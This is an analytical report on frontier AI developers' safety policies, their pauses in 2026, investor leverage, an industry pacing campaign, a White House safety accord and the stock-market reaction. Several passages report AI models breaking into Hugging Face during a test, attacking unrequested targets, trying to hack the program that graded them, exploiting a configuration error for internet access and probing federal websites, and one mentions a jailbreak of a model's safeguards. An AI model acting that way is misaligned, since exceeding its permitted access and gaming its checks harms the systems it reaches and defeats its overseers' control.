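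Nvidia has a clearer interest in a fast race. Its revenue in the year to January 2026 was more than $200 billion, compared with the $40 billion in total that it has agreed to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic. A slowdown would reduce developers' and cloud companies' need for new chips, which would probably hurt Nvidia more than softer competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could help it.

Google's interests conflict. If Anthropic slowed down alone, Google might win some of its customers and would still receive Anthropic's minimum payments, but its Anthropic shares would probably lose value. If Google had to slow down too, it would lose the chance to win those customers.

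The minimum payments should also make Google and Amazon less hostile to a short pause. Anthropic would pay them as much for six months of idle capacity as for six months of training, and they would save on electricity. A slowdown lasting years would matter more to them, because Anthropic would have less reason to sign another contract as large.

Even without votes, these investors can apply pressure through the money they have promised. Anthropic's access to a further $20 billion from Google depends partly on its revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer funding if Anthropic misses the targets. Amazon will provide $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches compute-capacity milestones. A slowdown could therefore put up to $35 billion of financing at risk. Google's purchase in the November placement reduces what it must provide later, so the total would be $25 billion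 if that purchase used up its full allowance. Either amount is small compared with Anthropic's cash. The terms also do not show that Google and Amazon want faster research, since lenders often set revenue targets to check that a borrower can repay.

Zinner, Rijo and Cape Fear Advisors all examine Anthropic's filings closely, and none describes an investor pressing the company to slow down or keep going. This is only weak evidence that no investor has done so, because an investor would probably make such a request in private.

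The best-known use of a supplier's leverage over a developer came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and main cloud supplier, but had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days. The episode shows that a supplier without a vote can help overturn a board's decision, at least when the staff are on the same side. It is not a case of an investor opposing a slowdown, because the board said that Altman was not consistently candid with it and did not mention the pace of development.

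## Promises to pause that depend on rivals, and the pauses that took place

Most frontier developers publish a safety policy describing how they handle dangerous models. These policies typically include conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made parts of their policies depend on what their rivals do.

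### Anthropic's original promise and its replacement

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, sets of precautions for increasingly capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models." The promise applied whatever rivals did, though Anthropic could revise it.

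The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several early revisions that kept the promise but loosened the rules around it. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed up to six months between full evaluations instead of three, because the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, and it activated that level the same month. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that theft by an insider would add little to that danger. That may be right, but the change invites suspicion because Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the requirement.

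Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that the level of catastrophic risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally."

The two lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither the developer's own staff nor even a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behavior and publish the findings. So it has promised to do certain work, but not to stop if the work fails to make the model safe.

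Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments." An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought the promise was unbreakable. But even a revisable promise constrains a company somewhat, because the company has to revise it in public and explain why, and Anthropic gave up that constraint when it dropped the promise.

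Anthropic's argument also assumes that rivals would not slow down if one company paused alone. In Gan's model, rivals did slow down somewhat, and the lone slowdown reduced risk about a quarter as much as a binding rule did.

The original policy influenced competitors. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But a developer gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping a training run, so these adoptions are weak evidence that rivals would follow a developer that paused.

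### When Anthropic would still delay a model

PC Gamer reports that the February version dropped explicit references to pausing. However, that version had an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and in April Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in situations the appendix does not cover. The July version of the appendix has three commitments.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
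| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
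| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has therefore not committed to delay in a close race with even one careless rival, where the pressure to race is greatest. The same is true when information is poor, because Anthropic has to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence about every relevant one. If a rival raises enough money to catch up, Anthropic loses its significant lead and its commitment to delay lapses.

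The appendix concerns precautions rather than speed. If every rival stopped training but none could make a strong safety argument, these commitments would not oblige Anthropic to stop too. The company says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

Anthropic also sets a high bar for what counts as a highly capable model. Either its AI must be able to replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress must double in speed, probably because of automated research. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. In July Anthropic specified that the second test would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without it.

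### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. It requires the company to reduce the risks sufficiently before deploying a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI added that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective."

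Anthropic's appendix allows it to raise its standards in response to more careful rivals, whereas OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its standards in response to a less careful one. The clause's last condition limits this reduction by requiring OpenAI to remain more careful than that rival, but how far its standards can fall still depends on the least careful developer.

The clause makes more sense for misuse than for accidents. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a second model with somewhat better safeguards may add little danger. But a rival's reckless release does not reduce the harm if OpenAI's own model escapes during training.

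Fortune (2025) reported that the line was one of the main targets of criticism when OpenAI published the new framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objected that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. It added that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI faced that problem in August 2026.

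### Policy changes and funding rounds

All of these changes came within a few weeks of a company raising money or preparing to.

| Policy change | Nearby funding event | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's original pause promise, September 19, 2023 | Amazon announces an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic | 6 days before the funding |
| Anthropic's longer evaluation interval, October 15, 2024 | Amazon announces another $4 billion | 5 weeks before the funding |
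| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 15, 2025 | OpenAI announces a round of up to $40 billion | 15 days after the funding |
| Anthropic's replacement of the pause promise, February 24, 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation | 12 days after the funding |
| Anthropic's clarification that it might still pause, April 2, 2026 | Google agrees in March to invest about $10 billion in Anthropic | Up to about a month after the funding |
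| Anthropic's narrower definition of a highly capable model, July 8, 2026 | Anthropic files confidentially for its listing | 5 weeks after the filing |

The February dates don't establish that investors wanted the pause promise gone. Anthropic first made that promise six days before Amazon announced its investment, so closeness in time would support the claim that money produces safety promises as well as the claim that it weakens them.

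These companies also raise money so often that almost any date is close to a funding deal. Anthropic agreed to new investments in at least four of the six months from November 2025 to April 2026. Progress in AI could also cause both events, since a more capable model attracts investors and forces a company to decide what its old promises require.

Dates alone cannot link a change in safety policy to an investor. Board minutes showing that the investor had asked for the change would establish the link, and so would a term tying payment to the policy, as SoftBank's published terms tied part of its payment to OpenAI's restructuring.

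Money could still have influenced the policies even if no particular funding round did. A promise to stop training becomes more expensive to keep as a company signs larger compute contracts, so its managers may become less willing to make one, even if no investor ever mentions it.

### OpenAI's pause in August

When Anthropic revised its policy, it noted that no developer had yet paused for safety while others moved ahead without strong precautions. A few weeks after the July version took effect, OpenAI paused some of its training, though no rival had agreed to do the same.

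| Event in 2026 | Dates | What stopped | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Some training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and existing products |
| OpenAI's second pause | September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Existing products |
| Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | From April | General release | Research and use by selected partners |
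| Government suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | From June 12 | Access for all customers | Anthropic's other models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing development. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development, as its framework required.

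The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Right after the July break-in, OpenAI had also stopped using its frontier models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restarted this work in stages. On August 18, many of the Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run also remained on hold, with no restart date.

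The framework's Critical clause therefore did have an effect, despite the earlier criticism. But OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough, and it had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, about five weeks after raising the alarm.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cited experts who said OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute investigating the Hugging Face break-in, which is separate from the cost of the pause. OpenAI's pause was far from complete. Anthropic spent about $750 million on compute for future models every two weeks in the first half of 2026, which gives a better sense of how much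 a complete stop could leave idle.

The pause had no visible effect on sales. By September 11, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI also told the FT that its annualized revenue grew by more than 70 percent in the third quarter, which included both of its pauses. But Altman had said the August pause would affect later models rather than the next one (Liu, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Any lost sales would come only after those models had been due for release.

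Liu also relays a suspicion among online commenters that AI companies could claim to be pausing for safety when a training run had in fact gone badly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. In this case the break-in supports OpenAI's explanation. So does a report that month by the UK government's AI Security Institute that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during its tests.

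Rivals did not match the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI, but not Anthropic, as pausing work, although Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by its own models during tests. The article adds that "neither is stopping."

### OpenAI's halt in September

The September halt began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, dates it later gave in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also restricted the models' internal use.

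The public learned of the halt late. An Associated Press story published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, dates the decision to September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. That is probably the date of the announcement, not the halt. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until October 23, in a statement covered by KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If all the work restarted on October 1, rivals relying on public statements would have believed for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused. In a joint pause, a delay that long would give a company time to cheat.

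While training was stopped, OpenAI also postponed a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar." Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

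OpenAI halted briefly even though it was seeking money from investors at the time. It later accepted a lower valuation than it had wanted, but the effect of the halt can't be separated from that of its other difficulties. The halt may even have helped with some audiences. OpenAI announced the product delay the day before AI executives met President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to prove that it could control its models.

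OpenAI now expects to stop again. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the halt, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. If OpenAI adopts that rule, short delays could become routine during training.

### Anthropic's withheld and suspended models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of how well the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave selected organizations access so they could strengthen their defenses. Anthropic gave up some revenue, but it kept the model for its own use and continued its research, so the decision limited sales rather than the pace of development.

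The US government imposed a much more abrupt stop on June 12. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order barring any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It had launched them only three days earlier, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

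Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor weaknesses that were already public, and said other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. It called the order disproportionate. Anthropic had to comply, so its compliance is no evidence that it would stop voluntarily.

The episode gives some idea of what a company can survive. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Liu, and the company still listed in November despite the suspension. But revenue might have grown faster without the suspension, and Anthropic could still sell its other models.

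### Why a pause of many months would be different

If a lead on benchmarks fades at the rate Rolfes estimates, a leading company would lose roughly 3 to 5 percent of its lead in a two-week pause and roughly half to three quarters of it in a year-long pause.

OpenAI's pauses also had fairly clear endpoints. Its engineers had to isolate training from the internet, move work to more secure systems and expand monitoring. A pause until researchers could show that a much more capable model was safe might have no predictable end, which would make it harder to reassure investors and staff.

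OpenAI also paused after its own models had caused trouble. A company in that position can protect itself from lawsuits, regulation and embarrassment by pausing, so its interests and the public's largely coincide. Supporters of a long slowdown want developers to pause before a serious accident, when the companies have less to gain from pausing.

The closest case to a long pause is the large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI left on hold in August. The company could still train smaller models and launch Astra while it waited.

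## The September 2026 proposal to slow development and how markets responded

OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and September 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In the same months, staff and executives at several developers were calling for a slowdown that would apply to all of them, which was harder to arrange. Their campaign began with an employees' statement in July and grew when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on September 12. On September 29, the leading developers signed a safety accord at the White House.

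### The July statement

"Pacing the Frontier," the petition that employees of frontier developers published in July, asks only that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signers say that AI companies believe they may be close to automating this research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also say that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration," and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once.

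Signing the letter did not commit anyone to the view that development should slow down now. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, gives this as one of the main reasons so many senior people could sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that there should be a plan for one. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down." The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes from such comments that the signers do not agree with one another.

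Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns AI could wipe out humanity, objected to the vagueness of the phrase "emerging risks." A reader may take it to mean models that break out of test environments, while some signers mean the end of civilization. The vagueness brought in more signatures, but it also made each one weaker evidence of what the signer would accept.

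Andrew Trask counted the signatures on the evening of July 28 and compared them with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Trask searched the petition's web page for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions in the signers' comments. Google as a whole employs far more than 10,219 people, so its figure can at best describe its AI staff. A copy of the list from the same day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,300 by August 4, according to a New Jersey congressman's statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible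 AI Innovation* (2026).

Anthropic's employees own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable, yet they signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's employees. This is some evidence that owning shares does not stop people from supporting a slowdown. But people who worry about AI are more likely to join Anthropic, and its employees could sign without much risk to their careers because Amodei and several other founders also signed.

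Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future." Two senior leaders at Google DeepMind signed, as did the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. According to Mowshowitz, the only frontier developer conspicuously missing was SpaceX's xAI. Its absence matters because a developer outside an agreement can catch up while the others slow down.

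### A call for the companies to negotiate

On September 3, five state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It called on all frontier laboratories to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, without waiting for Washington. The legislators wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly, let third parties verify it, and keep working together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race.

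The legislators said that AI was probably moving faster than governments could, and that the framework would not replace laws. They left the hardest terms for the companies to settle, including how to measure speed, what the limit should be and what would happen to a company that broke it. A statement from five state legislators also could not protect the companies from federal antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

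### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement and argued that companies should slow down now. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, but he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

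He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation in the essay to support this forecast.

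Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

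| Step | What it involves | Who has to act | What Anthropic committed to in the essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with employee-like access check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models | Each developer | To do it now, whatever rivals do |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | The whole industry, with government support where the law is an obstacle | Nothing on its own |
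| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and ways to verify them | Governments | Nothing on its own |

The only step that bound Anthropic was having evaluators, which does not by itself slow development. Evaluators would make it easier to check compliance with a later agreement, but only if rivals have them too, so Amodei asked governments to require them at every frontier developer.

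The length of the delay explains why Anthropic did not offer to carry out the second step alone. At the rate PitchBook's analyst estimated, a developer that stopped improving its models for two years would lose at least three quarters of its lead on benchmarks. Pacing would only slow development, so the actual loss would be smaller. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which would be possible only if they slowed down together.

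### How rivals and the government replied

*Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman and other AI leaders quickly backed Amodei. Altman, who had told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest," according to Axios, now supported a voluntary slowdown. He also told Fortune that safety standards were "not at a place" to push AI capabilities much further. This goes further than OpenAI's July endorsement of pacing as a future need, but it still sets no limit that an outsider could check.

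OpenAI halted training of its most capable models eight days after the essay appeared. The halt followed an incident with one of its research models, so it is not evidence that OpenAI accepted Amodei's plan.

Google's and xAI's positions are less clear. Some of Google DeepMind's leaders had signed the July statement, and both companies later signed the White House accord, but neither document commits a developer to slow down. Reports that month also described talks between developers about slowing down together. Such talks are not binding, but they can reveal whether rivals would accept similar terms.

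David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied that the companies were free to slow down. Legally this is mostly right, since a company can generally decide by itself to train fewer models or release them later. OpenAI's halts also show that a company can do this for a short time. But Amodei was asking for permission and help to slow down together, and the freedom to slow down alone does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. Sacks's reply works better against a company that uses its rivals as an excuse for taking no precautions.

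Trump opposed new rules and a slowdown. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the president continued to oppose federal legislation on AI and that Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete. The second step of Amodei's plan needed government support, so this opposition blocked more of the plan than any one rival's refusal would have.

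### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply and partly own some of these developers, did not sign.

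The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
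- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, how much compute it may use or how often it may release a model. The accord could still slow development indirectly, since a company might delay a model to repair controls that an auditor found were failing. But the company has promised to fix the problem, not to stop training in the meantime. OpenAI was in the middle of its own halt on the day Brockman signed, and the accord would have allowed it to continue training.

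The signers agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to make the measures law. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no enforcement mechanism. After the meeting, Amodei said that the companies needed to work together to win the AI race "and win safely." Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," a view that suits his company, which sells chips to all the competitors. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also backed the rapid expansion of data centers that day.

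The accord costs the companies little. Auditors and monitoring teams are far less expensive than idle training capacity, and because all six companies take on similar costs, none falls behind the others by complying. Even xAI, whose staff had been largely absent from the July statement, was willing to sign. The accord shows that competitors with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake can agree on safety measures that are cheap and don't change their relative positions, but it is weak evidence that they would agree to a measure that slows their growth.

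### What the companies had agreed by December

The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The September accord had no deadlines. The six companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with the task force on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

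| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

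In early December none of these dates had arrived, so no company had yet missed a deadline or completed a commitment that could be verified. The companies have committed to hiring auditors by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The last commitment is worded especially loosely, since a company could "aim" to hold a board meeting and not hold one. All the commitments remain voluntary.

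The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells these accredited assessments and would gain from stricter requirements. But the worry is reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

In November, Amodei (2026) reviewed progress on the three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He wrote that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. However, an external auditor who tests a company's controls need not have anything like an employee's access. On global coordination, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident and build some trust,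 but it does not limit what either country develops. The review mentions no agreed limit on the pace of development.

Amodei now proposed a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following this framework voluntarily. The second step of his September proposal had relied on companies coordinating with the government's support, but by November he was asking Congress for rules that would bind them all. Under a law, companies would not need to trust one another and would avoid some of the legal trouble with private agreements, but Congress and the president would first have to approve it.

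In the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," arguing that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's two halts suggest that one company can pause briefly, so his claim of infeasibility is more convincing for a long pause across the industry.

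The companies had partly achieved two of the three features that the state legislators had wanted. They had negotiated something jointly and outsiders would check some of it, but they had not agreed on a pace of development.

### Share prices on September 14

Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday, so the first day investors could trade on it was Monday, September 14. Roytburg recorded these changes about two hours after the market opened that morning.

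| Company or index | Change | Main connection to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | Down 5% to 6% | Sell chips |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Down almost 6% | Tracks chip companies |
| Nvidia | Down more than 3% | Sells chips |
| Amazon | Down about 1.6% | Builds data centers and sells cloud services |
| Meta | Up about 1.4% | Builds data centers and its own models |
| Microsoft | Up 1.6% | Builds data centers and sells cloud services |
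| Alphabet | Up almost 2% | Builds data centers and its own models |

Smaller companies that depend on constant data center construction also came under pressure.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, attributed the split to who pays for the AI race. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centers to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and earn money from what they already have, so their revenue could still rise while their spending falls. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it cut back on building warehouses and its cash flow surged. Nvidia doesn't have this option because its revenue comes from those companies' spending.

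Economists use an event study to estimate how much of a price change a particular piece of news caused. They estimate how the share would have moved without the news, usually from how it tends to move with the whole market. The abnormal return is the actual change minus this estimate. Suppose Nvidia fell 3.3 percent on a day when a broad market index fell 0.5 percent. If Nvidia normally moves one for one with the index, the market accounts for 0.5 points of the fall, and the abnormal return is −2.8 points. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index, the market accounts for a full point, and the abnormal return is −2.3 points.

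The essay may not have caused the unexplained part of the fall. Shares move every day for reasons nobody can identify. If Nvidia's unexplained daily changes had a standard deviation of 2 points (a made-up but plausible figure), an unexplained change of at least 2.8 points in either direction would occur on about one trading day in six, or about 40 times a year. Nvidia's fall alone would then be weak evidence that investors had reacted to anything in particular.

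The choice of comparison can even reverse the result. Nvidia fell about 3 points less than the chip index, so an event study that used that index as its benchmark would show Nvidia doing unusually well. That would not mean a slowdown helps Nvidia, because if the news hurt all chipmakers, comparing Nvidia with other chipmakers removes most of the effect the study is meant to measure.

Other news also moved prices that day. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt reached 5 percent, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits and make it more expensive to borrow for data centers, so they could explain at least part of the fall in shares of chipmakers and heavily indebted builders.

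The differences between companies are more informative than any single fall. Higher rates and expensive oil would tend to push down most technology shares, so they do not easily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Luria's explanation does, and it also explains the gap of about 5 points between Alphabet and Nvidia. Amazon fits it less well, because its shares fell even though it is one of the largest builders of data centers. A slowdown might reduce the value of Amazon's large stake in Anthropic, but Alphabet also owns a large stake, and its shares rose.

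Even a perfect measurement of the reaction would not show how much investors thought a slowdown would cost, because a share price reflects a possible loss multiplied by its probability. A fall of 2.8 percent could mean that investors saw a 10 percent chance of an event that would cut Nvidia's value by 28 percent, or a 50 percent chance of one that would cut it by 5.6 percent. Monday's price changes also could reflect only new information, and investors had known since July that many AI employees wanted the option to slow down, and since August that OpenAI had paused some training.

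Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was coming. He said the developers had not announced a moratorium on training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." Dan Ives, another analyst, expected spending to continue even if OpenAI and Anthropic did slow, because Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. He also pointed out that China was not slowing down. Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, had raised another $5 billion that weekend. If most investors shared these doubts, prices would have moved little no matter how harmful a real slowdown might be.

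The largest gap in the evidence is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares on September 14, so the prices show only how investors valued the companies around them. Two months later, Anthropic sold shares for more than it had planned to ask. Its chief executive's call for a slowdown had evidently not deterred buyers, though they may have expected no slowdown to happen.

### Saving money or buying safety

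The rise in the big spenders' shares lends some support to the view that the campaign had commercial motives. A company in an expensive race can save money if everyone slows down, and a safety warning is a more attractive way to propose this than a complaint about costs. OpenAI was making large losses and began seeking another $30 billion the month Amodei's essay appeared. A joint slowdown would have let it put off some spending without falling behind. Amodei's assurance about commercial advantage also fits this view, since a joint slowdown could preserve the position of the companies already in front.

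But the companies that would save the most were not leading the campaign. Luria's argument applies best to Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which can choose to build fewer data centers. Anthropic owes the minimum payments in its compute contracts regardless, so it would save much less in the short run. Its operating loss was also a small fraction of OpenAI's. Yet Amodei was the loudest advocate of pacing, as Duball notes. The chief executives of Google and Meta signed only an accord that does not limit spending.

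A slowdown could also hurt the leaders, depending on its terms. Meta and others could catch up, as Ives described, if a limit applied only to the most capable models, while the order of the companies would change less if everyone had to slow by the same proportion. A developer that mainly wanted to protect its position would therefore insist on a proportional limit. Amodei's September summary of the plan refers to "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" but does not specify which kind.

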